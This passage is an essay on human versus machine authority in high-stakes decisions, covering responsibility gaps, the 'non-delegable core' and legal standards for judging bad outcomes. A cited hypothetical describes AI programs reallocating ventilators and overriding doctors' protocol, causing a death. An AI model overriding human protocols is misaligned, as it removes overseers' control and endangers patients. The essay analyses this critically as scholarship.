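Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. McCarthy thought the answer was nothing, but Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene.

An "ought not" of this kind needs a reason that still holds when the machine does the job well. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) sums up Weizenbaum's reason as computers' lack of compassion and wisdom. If compassion matters because it leads to better sentences, a machine that reached the same sentences without it would meet the objection. Weizenbaum's "even if" fits better with the view that compassion matters for its own sake, because a person facing prison deserves a judge who understands what prison would be like.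 On that view, better software would not meet the objection. But the argument covers a limited class of decisions, since few people think a tax assessment is illegitimate because the inspector felt nothing. Weizenbaum had in mind functions that involve respect, understanding and love between people.

DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* is a recent argument in the same spirit, based on what machines cannot do. DeVita imagines an emergency department after a large road accident, where doctors have to combine medical facts with moral considerations, and both change as patients arrive. He thinks people learn to do this by living among other people, which no AI system has done. He is responding to the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, who would train a system on people's judgments about questions such as who should receive a kidney,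 after removing the effects of bias. DeVita points to cases in which chatbots gave disastrous responses to people in distress, though he admits that such cases are rare. Although they are good evidence that those chatbots were unsafe, they do little to show that no system could ever sort casualties well.

### The responsibility gap

Another argument for human authority is about responsibility, and it applies however well machines decide. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Matthias argued that learning systems can produce outcomes that no one controlled or could have foreseen.

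Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because of a rule a programmer wrote. The programmer chose the rule and could have worked out whom it would exclude. If the software learns from past loans instead, the programmer chooses the data and the learning procedure, and training produces the pattern the software applies. Nobody chose that pattern, so nobody controlled the refusal in the ordinary way. The refusal would also have been hard to predict, because the pattern may depend on thousands of interacting numbers. If the software keeps learning after the bank installs it, the pattern may not have existed when the programmer last tested the software.

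Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He argued that if an autonomous weapon picks its own target and kills someone it should not have, no one can fairly be held responsible, because the programmers may have warned that this could happen, the commander did not pick the target, and punishing the weapon would be meaningless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

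One reply is that the commander is still responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander keeps control because they could have chosen not to activate the weapon. This argument works well if the commander knew that the weapon sometimes mistakes civilians for soldiers. They could not foresee which civilian would die, but they knowingly took the risk, like a driver who sets off with bad brakes. The argument does not cover kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. It also works badly when there is no single decision to activate the system, as when small updates gradually change what it does.

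*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) gives a harder example. A group of AI programs manages a hospital's equipment and moves ventilators between patients according to its own forecasts, overriding the doctors' protocol. A patient dies, but the doctors did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen this particular death.

Several people may still share responsibility. The hospital gave the programs the power to override the protocol, and the developer may have tested them badly. Under joint and several liability, a court can make any one defendant pay for all of a harm that several caused together, so the family would not first have to work out how much each one contributed. Shared responsibility works well for compensation when there were several faults, but less well for punishment, because a person who made a small mistake may not deserve to suffer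 for a death. The philosopher John Danaher calls the resulting problem a retribution gap.

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that placing responsibility on individuals is sometimes impossible. They set four requirements for any scheme that divides responsibility. Each individual's share must reflect a causal contribution, no share may exceed what that individual could foresee, at least one individual must have a real share, and the shares must account for the whole outcome. They score a machine's independence by multiplying how often it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. In their model, no scheme can meet all four requirements if this score is above a certain level and people and machines influence one another in a loop.

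The result holds only within the paper's model, and the requirement to account for the whole outcome is easy to doubt. When a patient dies of a drug reaction that nobody could have predicted, most people accept that nobody is fully responsible. Someone who accepts the same about the ventilators can drop the requirement, which removes the contradiction. The paper's tests on 3,000 simulated groups check the mathematics but don't show what happens in hospitals.

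In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe his alternative as forward-looking, corrective responsibility. After the death, the hospital can retrain, restrict or stop using the programs without first finding a person who foresaw the harm. This addresses how to prevent further deaths, and it resembles Masley's point that engineers can repair a faulty computer. But the patient's family may also want to know why the patient lost the ventilator, and they wouldn't learn that from a repair.

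Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability. Even if nobody is to blame for the death, the hospital can explain to the family why it let the programs override the protocol, much as Waymo can answer for its cars. The responsibility gap is therefore a reason to make someone answer for the system. It does not show that this person must have allocated each ventilator, unless Sparrow is right that some acts, such as killing in war, require someone to be responsible for each one.

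### Delegation and the power to dismiss

Business owners faced a similar problem with employees long before computers. Klein's distinction between original and derived judgment comes from his work with Kirsten Foss and Nicolai Foss on how firms delegate under Knightian uncertainty. In their theory, only owners have original judgment, but they can give employees wide freedom to use derived judgment on their behalf. An employee may then put a factory to a profitable use the owner never considered, or may waste the firm's money on a pet project. Owners try to encourage such discoveries and discourage such waste through pay, penalties, performance reviews and rules for settling disputes.

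On this view, a bank's owner keeps authority without personally approving any loans, because the owner can appoint and dismiss loan officers. The owner can also replace software, but the threat of dismissal, which makes an officer more careful before anything goes wrong, has no effect on software. The owner has to rely instead on testing, monitoring and limits on what the software may do.

Dismissal also comes too late for some people. If the bank replaces its software in March, the applicants it wrongly refused in February still have no loan, so the owner also needs the power to reverse those refusals. Reversal repairs much of the damage from a refused loan, but it can't undo a mistaken killing.

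The power to dismiss is also of little use if the owner cannot tell that the software is deciding badly, or has no replacement. A bank that has closed its lending department may have to keep software it distrusts. The power to appoint and dismiss the decider is therefore enough for authority over a general policy if mistakes are visible, someone can reverse them, and a replacement is available. That power does not give authority over a particular decision before it takes effect.

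### A person present in the act of deciding

Engin and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a machine to make some government decisions, even under good supervision. They call these decisions the Non-Delegable Core, an idea Zeynep Engin and David Hand introduced in 2025. The core contains decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say a person with authority must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", so supervising from a distance or checking the output afterwards is not enough.

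Engin and colleagues base their argument on the difference between answerability and accountability and, unlike Weizenbaum, take no position on whether machines decide worse than people. Engineers can make a system answerable by recording its outputs and letting others inspect its logic. Accountability requires a human agent or institution that bears responsibility and can be punished, removed or overruled. They hold that legitimate authority has to pass from the public to the decision-maker through an unbroken chain, and that a chain ending in a machine leads to nobody who can be held accountable.

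"Human Authority over Uncertain Decisions and Accountability for Automated Ones" rejects the argument that a decision is human if people wrote the rules behind it. Decisions in the core are those that no existing rule covers, it argues, and people who wrote a rule did not decide a case they never imagined. It also argues that having a second AI system check the first does not help, because the chain gets longer but still does not end in a person. The objection it takes most seriously is that software can be more consistent than a government office, and easier to inspect and challenge. It accepts that these qualities can improve a decision, but says they do not make anyone accountable for it.

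The reply about rules running out is convincing for moral judgments that are hard to write as rules, but less convincing for the rest of the core. Stopping a pension because the pensioner has died affects an important right, but the rule is easy to write. A person might be needed to correct a false report of death, but that is a reason to offer a quick appeal, not to involve a person in every payment.

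Engin and colleagues' own description of older governments also weakens the claim. Ministers answered for all their civil servants' decisions, including those they never saw. If that was legitimate, it is unclear why a minister could not answer for software in the same way. Engin and colleagues could reply that a civil servant was present even when the minister was not, but they would then have to explain what the civil servant added, without appealing to better judgment. The best answer may be that a civil servant can refuse to carry out a decision, though this helps only if refusing is realistic.

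A person's presence in a decision can also become a formality. Engin and colleagues describe a paradox in which, as a system performs better, people become less able to second-guess it and face more pressure to defer to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which important decisions the leading AI developers will keep for people. Anthropic, for example, is considering human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but has not specified which ones. The paper proposes that companies disclose how they ensure that the people approving such decisions can form their own judgment, because approvers who cannot may rubber-stamp what the AI proposes.

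### A right to a better decision

Some laws give people affected by a decision a right to human review, but legal scholars disagree about whether any principle justifies it. Aziz Huq examined the possible principles in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), and Cary Coglianese summed up the opposing position in the title of a 2024 essay, *A Right to a Better Decision*.

*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) explains Huq's argument that machine decisions already contain human judgments, which developers made in advance. In Huq's view, people who want a human decision want human judgment at a particular time, after the machine has classified someone. They object that machines can be biased and may treat applicants as numbers. Huq replies that people can be biased too, and that developers may be able to correct a biased machine. A bored official may also treat an applicant as a number, and a fast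 decision can be more respectful than a long wait. Huq concludes that these objections support a right to a decision that meets certain standards, whoever or whatever makes it, and calls for a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

Cox illustrates the approach with animals on the road. Experienced drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving may put them in a ditch. A driverless car may follow this rule more reliably than a person but respond badly the first time it encounters a kangaroo. If kangaroos are rare enough, the car can still be the better driver overall. Huq's approach works well for this example because people largely agree on what a better driver is. It doesn't cover who should explain the collision to the animal's owner or to a passenger, so a right to a better decision still needs separate rules about accountability.

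Huq made an exception for decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgments. Cox doubts that the exception still holds in its original form, because it partly reflected what machines could do in 2020. Language models can now write plausible moral arguments, so a defender of machines could ask whether those arguments are better than a person's.

### Why a rational judge may hide the real reason

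Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks both sides have overlooked normative uncertainty, which is doubt about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. For example, a driverless car might predict exactly who will die if it turns and who will die if it doesn't, but its owner could still be unsure whether it should turn.

She first uses normative uncertainty to argue against the claim that people should make important decisions because only people can give aligned explanations. Her example is an imaginary lawsuit, *Primo v. Turner*. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, sees an empty driverless car speeding towards a crowded junction where a van full of law students has broken down. She can hack the car and make it pull over, but only to the right, where Primo is cycling. She does this knowing the car will hit him. Primo sues for battery, and Turner replies that she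 acted out of necessity to save the people at the junction.

The judge, Hugh Mann, assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two theories of what a judge ought to do. Under the first, Primo can recover damages because Turner used him as a mere means of saving others. Under the second, Turner wins because public necessity is a complete defence. Under both, the case has an obvious answer, and ruling for the wrong party or for the wrong reasons would be a serious wrong.

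Since both options look equally good to him, Mann can rationally toss a coin. Suppose it favours Turner. He could issue an ordinary ruling that public necessity is a complete defence, or he could add that he found the case hard and tossed a coin. The honest version is a different ruling, and each theory judges it separately:

| Ruling | If Primo should win (0.5) | If Turner should win (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
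| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, because necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, with the coin toss disclosed | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Either ordinary ruling has a 50% chance of being right, while the honest one has none. A judge who wants to do the right thing will therefore leave the coin out of his opinion and give a respectable legal reason for ruling in Turner's favour, even though that isn't why he ruled that way.

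Cox argues that the problem can arise without coins or equal probabilities. If Mann broke the tie by asking which party could more easily bear the loss, a ruling that gave this reason would again be unacceptable under both theories. Easy cases raise a related problem, because when every theory a judge finds plausible leads to the same result, the opinion does not show which theory the judge would follow in a harder case.

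The argument follows from its assumptions, but it works only if both theories treat candour as a mistake. If Mann also took seriously a theory that requires judges to disclose their doubts, the honest ruling could become the best one. Cox replies that theories of judging cannot be adapted to fit every case, so in some cases no plausible theory will permit disclosure. That seems right, but it does not show how common such cases are.

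Her argument also depends on demands specific to judicial opinions. A doctor who follows the cautious rule from the earlier example can tell colleagues that the evidence left the choice open. Admitting this does not make the treatment wrong, and it may make the explanation more convincing. Normative uncertainty is a much weaker obstacle to an aligned explanation in professions that accept doubt as a reason.

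Withholding a reason also differs from being unable to give one. Mann remembers the coin, so an inquiry with the power to question him could in principle get the truth. A machine whose workings nobody understands may have no reason in a form people can understand. Cox shows that a judge's published explanation can be unaligned even when the judge behaves well, but she does not show that people and machines are equally unable to explain themselves. Her argument also does not measure how often people know their own reasons, which would require experiments.

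### Whether a machine needs a fixed objective

Cox argues that normative uncertainty also weakens the case for machines. Developers usually give a machine a set of rules or an objective to pursue. If they are unsure which theory of law is correct, they may just build in the most plausible one. She thinks this is irrational for two reasons, which she illustrates with an imaginary "Chief Justice Robot".

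Suppose the developers think one theory is 51% likely to be correct, and this theory permits a ruling for either party. Under the rival theory, only the plaintiff should win. A ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories. But a robot that follows only the more likely theory might rule for the defendant, needlessly taking a 49% chance of being wrong.

The stakes can matter even when one theory is much more plausible. Suppose the favoured theory is 90% likely to be correct, and under this theory a ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake that does 1 unit of harm. Under the other theory, a ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake that does 100 units. Ruling for the plaintiff then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, compared with 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the defendant. The robot should rule for the plaintiff, although the theory behind that ruling is probably false. With these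 probabilities, this holds whenever the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one.

These examples are convincing against a robot programmed with only one theory, but they do not rule out one programmed with both theories, along with their probabilities and stakes. Cox anticipates this objection and replies that different theories may have no common scale of harm. One may treat a broken promise as slightly worse than an unpaid debt, while another regards the two as impossible to compare. This problem has no generally accepted solution, but human judges face it too, so it gives them no advantage over the robot.

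People may have an advantage when a new case changes the theories. A litigant might point to a feature of the case that makes a judge take a previously dismissed theory seriously. A robot with a fixed list of theories and fixed probabilities could not do this until its developers updated it.

Newer designs are meant to avoid fixing everything in advance. Cox discusses a proposal by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. In an assistance game, the machine tries to achieve a person's objective, which it isn't given at the start, and may act cautiously or ask a question. In the example above, the robot's best option without asking has an expected loss of 0.9. If a question would reveal the correct theory with certainty, the robot should ask whenever the harm from asking, including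 delay, is less than 0.9.

An assistance game still gives the machine the aim of serving the person's objective. It also works best when the person knows what that objective is. Uncertainty about what someone wants is uncertainty about a fact, whereas Mann is unsure what he ought to want. If the robot asked him how to treat public necessity, he could only say that he was torn. Cox makes a similar point about systems that infer objectives from behaviour, arguing that what people do is a poor guide to what they should aim for.

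Language models fit the description of a hard-wired judge even less well. Their developers set training objectives, such as predicting the next word in a text, but do not have to choose a theory of law. A model can describe both theories in *Primo v. Turner*, explain why each matters and report uncertainty. This does not prove that the uncertainty affects its ruling in a sensible way. Still, only some designs require one theory to be built into the machine.

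Cox accepts that newer machines might be suitable even for courts if they deal with issues one at a time in conversation with people. She also suggests that judges use language models to find conflicts between their own principles. Judge Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has used ChatGPT more modestly, to test his intuitions about common knowledge.

Cox would therefore ask how much to settle at once, rather than whether people or machines decide better. She calls this the scope of choice and compares it to choosing a set menu or ordering each dish separately. Driving suits a broad scope because there is no time to reflect in an emergency, and human drivers rely on rules too. Courts may need a narrow scope because hard cases are part of their job. Cox offers no general method for choosing the scope. A bank's routine loans seem closer to driving, since most applications raise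 questions the bank has already answered. An application that exposes a conflict between two ideas of fairness is closer to *Primo v. Turner*.

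## How professions and courts judge human decisions that turned out badly

Under the argument for human authority, whoever weighed the doubts must explain the choice to a competent forum after a bad outcome. Courts and professions have long held such inquiries, and their rules show how good the explanation has to be. It is usually enough that competent people could have made the same choice with the information available at the time, and the decision-maker does not have to prove that the choice was right.

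### What competent colleagues would accept

In August 1954 John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital, which passes an electric current through the brain to cause a convulsion. Nobody had warned him that the convulsion could break bones. Dr Allfrey gave him no drug to relax his muscles, and the nurses left his limbs free to move. The convulsion drove the heads of both thigh bones through their sockets and fractured his pelvis on each side.

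Bolam's expert witness, Dr Randall, had given relaxant drugs to every patient since 1953. The hospital's experts gave them only to selected patients, because the drugs carried a small risk of death. Friern's figures included eight deaths after the therapy, at least five of them in patients who had received relaxants. Fractures like Bolam's were extremely rare, and one doctor had seen a single case in 50,000 patients. The doctors were therefore weighing two remote dangers without clear evidence of which was worse. Randall accepted that many competent doctors disagreed with him about the drugs.

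In the Queen's Bench Division case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury did not have to decide which practice was better. But a doctor could not "pig-headedly" continue with an old technique against practically all informed opinion. McNair also warned the jurors not to look at the events of 1954 through "1957 spectacles". They found for the hospital.

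Allfrey gave relaxants to every patient he treated in the week after the accident, and Bolam's lawyer argued that this showed he knew he had been wrong. Allfrey replied that he was being careful until he could discuss his technique with his senior colleague. McNair told the jury that if that explanation was true, the change proved nothing. Treating every later precaution as a confession would discourage doctors from learning from accidents.

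In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, a House of Lords case from the 1980s, Lord Scarman said that showing in hindsight that an operation was unnecessary does not prove negligence if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the decision to operate when the doctors made it.

### When expert support is not enough

The obvious weakness of this test is that experts can share a bad habit. The House of Lords addressed this in a case about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who went into St Bartholomew's Hospital in London with croup in January 1984. When he had trouble breathing, a nurse called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, who did not come. Patrick later stopped breathing and his heart stopped, which caused catastrophic brain damage.

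The health authority admitted that Horn should have made sure a doctor saw Patrick. But a visit would have saved him only if the doctor had put a tube into his airway before the final crisis, and Horn said that she would not have done so. The trial judge believed her, so the court had to decide whether that hypothetical decision not to use a tube would have been negligent. Experts disagreed about that too.

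In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), Lord Browne-Wilkinson held in the House of Lords that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. He thought this would very rarely be right when competent experts sincerely held the opinion. The court found that the defence experts' opinion had a logical basis, so the claim failed, nearly fourteen years after Patrick Bolitho's injury.

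Two earlier cases illustrate opinions without a logical basis. In *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor knew that a maternity patient's septic spots contained organisms that can cause puerperal fever, a dangerous infection after childbirth, but did not give her penicillin. Other doctors testified that they would have done the same, and the Court of Appeal still found him negligent. In *Edward Wong*, solicitors in Hong Kong handed over a buyer's money in exchange for the other side's promise to complete the paperwork. This was the local custom, but the Privy Council found it negligent after a solicitor disappeared with the money. In both cases the danger was serious and the precaution was easy. Patrick's case was harder because putting a tube into a small child's airway has its own risks.

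### Risks that the patient should weigh

Nadine Montgomery was pregnant, had diabetes and was just over five feet tall. Women with diabetes tend to have larger babies, and they have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she considered against their interests.

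McLellan had decided to offer Montgomery a caesarean if the baby was likely to weigh more than 4 kg, and she estimated the weight at 3.9 kg. Ultrasound estimates have a margin of error of 10% either way, so the true weight could have been from about 3.5 to 4.3 kg. She ignored the margin because allowing for it would have meant caesareans for nearly all diabetic women. She also calculated the weight for a date five days before the planned delivery. The baby weighed 4.25 kg. His shoulder became stuck, he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes, and he developed cerebral palsy.

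The Scottish courts applied the test from *Bolam* and rejected the claim because some responsible doctors would not have mentioned the risk either. The UK Supreme Court reversed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a ruling that also applies in England. The judges accepted that identifying a treatment's risks takes medical skill. But how much risk a patient is willing to run depends partly on non-medical factors. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

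The duty to disclose risks has exceptions for emergencies, for patients who do not want to know, and for information that would seriously damage a patient's health. The UK Supreme Court also said that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because that depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives are available. Rudner similarly argued that the strength of evidence required depends on how bad a mistake would be. McLellan could estimate the chance of a difficult birth, but she had no special expertise in how much that risk should matter to Montgomery.

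### Directors and the business judgment rule

Courts give company directors more freedom than doctors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not replace the directors' judgment with its own, however much money the company lost. A shareholder can rebut it by showing, for example, that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in gathering information. The directors then usually have to prove that the transaction was fair.

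Langenbucher's *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024) links this leniency to shareholders' preference for boards that take risks. Directors often have little time, and the law lets them rely on experience and intuition. The law treats other company decisions more strictly. For example, a bank manager cannot excuse ignorance of the bank's cybersecurity risks by arguing that measuring them would have been expensive.

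The most famous case in which directors lost is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, and arranged to sell it for $55 a share. The shares were trading at about $37, so the offer looked generous. But the price came from a rough calculation of how much a buyer could borrow and repay, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

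The board approved the sale in about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes, and the directors had no valuation study or written summary of the terms. None of them had read the merger agreement. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but they did not ask how he had arrived at the range.

The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. Their long experience did not help them because they had applied it to almost no information, and a premium over the market price meant little if the market undervalued the company. The directors also relied on a Delaware statute that protects directors who trust reports from company officers. The court answered that reliance must be in good faith and "not blind". It also found that Van Gorkom had known too little about the deal for his talk to count as such a report.

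The court faulted the directors' procedure even though Trans Union's shareholders received nearly 50% more than the market price. The practical effect of the case is more doubtful. Boards learned to commission valuations and keep thorough minutes, which can improve a decision or only make it look careful. In 1986 Delaware also allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. Directors may therefore have to explain their decisions but face little penalty if the explanation is poor.

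### Government agencies and the reasons they give

Judges who review government agencies' decisions also try not to make those decisions themselves. American courts ask whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons connecting that evidence to its choice. They judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend it later with better ones.

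In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to fit belts that passengers could easily detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. The court held that this doubt might justify rejecting the belts, but that the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. The judges accepted that evidence often leaves a regulatory question open and that officials must then use judgment, but said an agency could not justify its choice just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It had to explain why the uncertainty supported dropping the rule rather than more research or a different rule.

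Courts occasionally demand an aligned explanation by checking whether the stated reason for a decision is the real one, though they rarely do this with government agencies. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Officials said the question would help enforce voting rights law, but the record suggested that they had wanted it for some time and had looked for a reason afterwards.

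### A morbidity and mortality conference

Doctors also answer to one another outside the courts. At a morbidity and mortality conference, members of a hospital department discuss deaths and complications. Practice varies between hospitals, but a typical discussion of a patient who died from a missed infection might go as follows.

1. **Presentation.** A doctor who was involved, often a trainee, presents the case after going through the patient's records.
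2. **Reconstruction.** The presenter sets out events in order, including the symptoms on arrival, who examined the patient, which tests the doctors ordered and when each result came back. A result that arrived at six in the evening cannot explain or condemn a decision made at noon.
3. **Questions.** Colleagues ask what else the illness could have been, why nobody ordered a blood culture and whether the trainee called a senior doctor. They may also discuss research on similar cases.
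4. **Causes.** The group considers what contributed to the death. One doctor may have misread a symptom, but the laboratory may also have been closed all weekend.
5. **Follow-up.** Someone takes responsibility for a change, such as weekend laboratory cover, and ideally reports back at a later meeting.

The conference is mainly for learning, so other bodies usually handle discipline and compensation. In Bovens's terms, the forum can question and judge, but the consequences are mostly informal, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues. Many American states keep such reviews out of court so that doctors can speak frankly with less risk, but this also means the patient's family may never hear the best account of what happened.

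### The doctor who did not treat

These procedures differ in severity, but the people running them look for much the same things. Suppose the doctor in the earlier treatment example, whose patient had a 5–30% chance of disease, decided not to treat and the patient died. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar decision by a real doctor in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

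Neil McCulloch, 39, went into hospital twice in the spring of 2012 with chest pain and fluid around his heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, saw him on 3 April and did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. McCulloch went home on 6 April and died the next day, when the fluid compressed his heart.

Labinjoh had studied an ultrasound scan and found no convincing sign of dangerous pressure on the heart. She then visited McCulloch, who looked much better and told her he had no chest pain. She did not know that he had gone home and come back, because nobody told her and his records appeared continuous. A forum therefore has to consider both what the doctor knew and what a competent doctor would have found out. In the treatment example, the doctor would have to explain why the evidence supported a range of 5–30% and whether anything in the patient's history should have narrowed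 it.

Labinjoh had no firm diagnosis, and no clinical trial had shown that anti-inflammatory drugs reduce fluid around the heart. The trial judge found her negligent for not ordering another scan before McCulloch left hospital, although he could not conclude that a scan would have saved him. An appeal court overturned the finding of negligence. The blood test in the example raises the same question of whether the doctor should have obtained more information first. If the test was quick and harmless, deciding without it would be hard to defend. If the result would have come three days too late, that helps explain why the doctor decided without it.

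Labinjoh considered draining the fluid with a needle and advised against it. The experts disagreed about the drugs. One would have prescribed them even to a patient without pain, to reduce the fluid. Another saw no clear benefit without pain and was concerned about McCulloch's stomach problems. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, so Labinjoh had not been negligent. The doctor in the example could defend the decision in the same way, because the range includes the 20% threshold for treatment. But a colleague who followed the cautious rule and treated the same patient could defend that decision equally well. The peer standard excludes careless choices but often allows two opposite ones.

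Dr Labinjoh wrote in her note, "I am not certain where to go for a diagnosis from here." Admitting doubt did not make her negligent. The note was incomplete, but the judge accepted her evidence about what it left out. A doctor who had written nothing would have depended entirely on memory and on the judge's trust. A good note in the example would give the estimated range, the reason for not waiting for the test and the symptoms for which the patient should return.

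Under *Montgomery*, the doctor in the example may also have had to discuss treatment with the patient. If the patient thought a missed illness even slightly worse than the doctor did, that could have changed the decision. In *McCulloch*, however, the UK Supreme Court limited this duty. Professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable, so a doctor need not mention a treatment that they and a responsible body of colleagues consider unsuitable, even if other responsible doctors would offer it. The doctor in the example could hardly call treatment unreasonable, though, because the evidence was so close to the threshold.

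### Do peers protect one another?

A critic could object that the professions are judging themselves. A doctor's colleagues may sympathise because they could easily have made the same mistake, or because they will need the same sympathy later. Several of the witnesses who supported Allfrey gave electroconvulsive therapy much as he did, so a verdict against him would have condemned their practice too.

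The test also favours customary practice. When Warren and Marshall first argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, many doctors would have defended a colleague who kept recommending rest and a bland diet, and few would have defended one who prescribed antibiotics, even though the second was closer to the truth. Peer review is good at catching doctors who fall below the usual standard, but it can miss errors in the standard itself.

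Under *Bolitho*, judges can reject a professional custom that makes no sense, and since *Montgomery* they no longer let doctors alone decide which risks a patient should hear about. But judges rarely reject expert opinion, and they usually need other experts to show them what is wrong with it. *McCulloch* also gave the profession back part of the decision about what to disclose.

Some of this leniency has a good reason, which Lord Denning gave in a warning that McNair read to the *Bolam* jury. If hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients. Even a fair forum can have this effect if it meets only after certain kinds of harm. If 1,000 patients each have a 17.5% chance of disease, the midpoint in the treatment example, treating nobody leaves 175 sick patients untreated. Treating everybody does more harm in total, but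 no illness is missed, so no inquiry into a missed illness follows. Doctors who want to avoid such inquiries therefore have a reason to treat too much. Knowing that the outcome was bad may also distort reviewers' judgment of the decision, which experiments can test.

### When the decision-maker relied on a system

All these procedures assume that the decision-maker can discuss the evidence. Langenbucher examines whether that assumption holds when a board follows an AI system's advice. Her example is a company considering whether to sell shares to the public for the first time. Traditionally, analysts might predict the share price from the company's return on equity, using figures from similar listed companies. Directors can understand and question this method.

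An AI system may find its own predictors in a much larger set of data. Some, such as a credit rating, make obvious sense, but others could be the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. If nobody can see how the system reaches its results (a "black box"), the directors will not know which of these mattered. They could ignore the forecast, but it may well be better than the traditional one.

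Existing law lets us compare the system to a technical tool, such as a spreadsheet, or to an outside expert. The board must make sure that a tool is of good quality and that people use it properly, but it has to do more when it relies on an expert. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely on an outside expert in good faith, if they chose the expert with reasonable care and reasonably believed the matter was within the expert's competence. German courts also require directors to check whether the advice is plausible. In one case, a board increased the company's capital on the advice of a lawyer who sat on its supervisory board, and the plan turned out to be illegal. The court held that the directors should have tested the advice against their own knowledge and experience.

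Langenbucher argues that neither comparison fits. A director who suspects that an expert has overlooked something can ask and expect a causal explanation. A black-box system may not be able to provide one, and a list of the variables it used will not help if the mistake lies elsewhere, such as in the data. She would vary the board's duties according to how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of it the board delegates. A system that merely suggests a promising new antibiotic raises little difficulty, because the board can treat the chance of error as an ordinary business risk. A system that selects a new board member is more troubling, especially if the directors doubt the candidate but assume that the system's judgment is better than theirs.

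Langenbucher leaves open exactly what directors should do in that case. They could check the system's record, though she does not develop this possibility. A board could ask how accurate the system's forecasts were for the last fifty companies that sold shares, and whether they went wrong for companies like its own. This would give the directors grounds for relying on the system without understanding each forecast. It would not show whether something had changed since those sales, but a conversation with an expert might settle that kind of doubt.

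In medicine, reliance on software could also change the peer standard. If most competent doctors come to follow a diagnostic system, a doctor who follows it can easily show that colleagues would have done the same, while one who overrides it and loses a patient will have to explain the override. Doctors may then defer to the system even when they have good reasons to doubt it, and their agreement with one another would partly reflect the software's influence.

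Courts have already dealt with lawyers who relied on AI. In *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment, the High Court in London considered two cases in which court documents cited authorities that did not exist. In one, a barrister had cited five such authorities against a London council. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. It referred the lawyers to their professional regulators.

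Under the ruling, the lawyer remains responsible however convincing the output looked. That is reasonable because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists. But a director cannot look up what investors will pay for shares next month, and a doctor may learn whether a diagnostic system was right only after the patient has died.

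## Rules that make organisations answer for automated decisions

The High Court could refer the lawyers in *Ayinde* to their regulators because a professional was answerable for every document. When a bank's software refuses a loan, there may be no such professional, so laws on automated decisions usually make the organisation answer instead. EU data protection law calls this organisation the controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, and American lending law calls it the creditor. Its main duty is to tell the person affected what happened and why, and in Europe the controller must often let that person challenge the result. Neither the controller nor the creditor has to show that someone weighed the evidence well.

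### When a score counts as a decision

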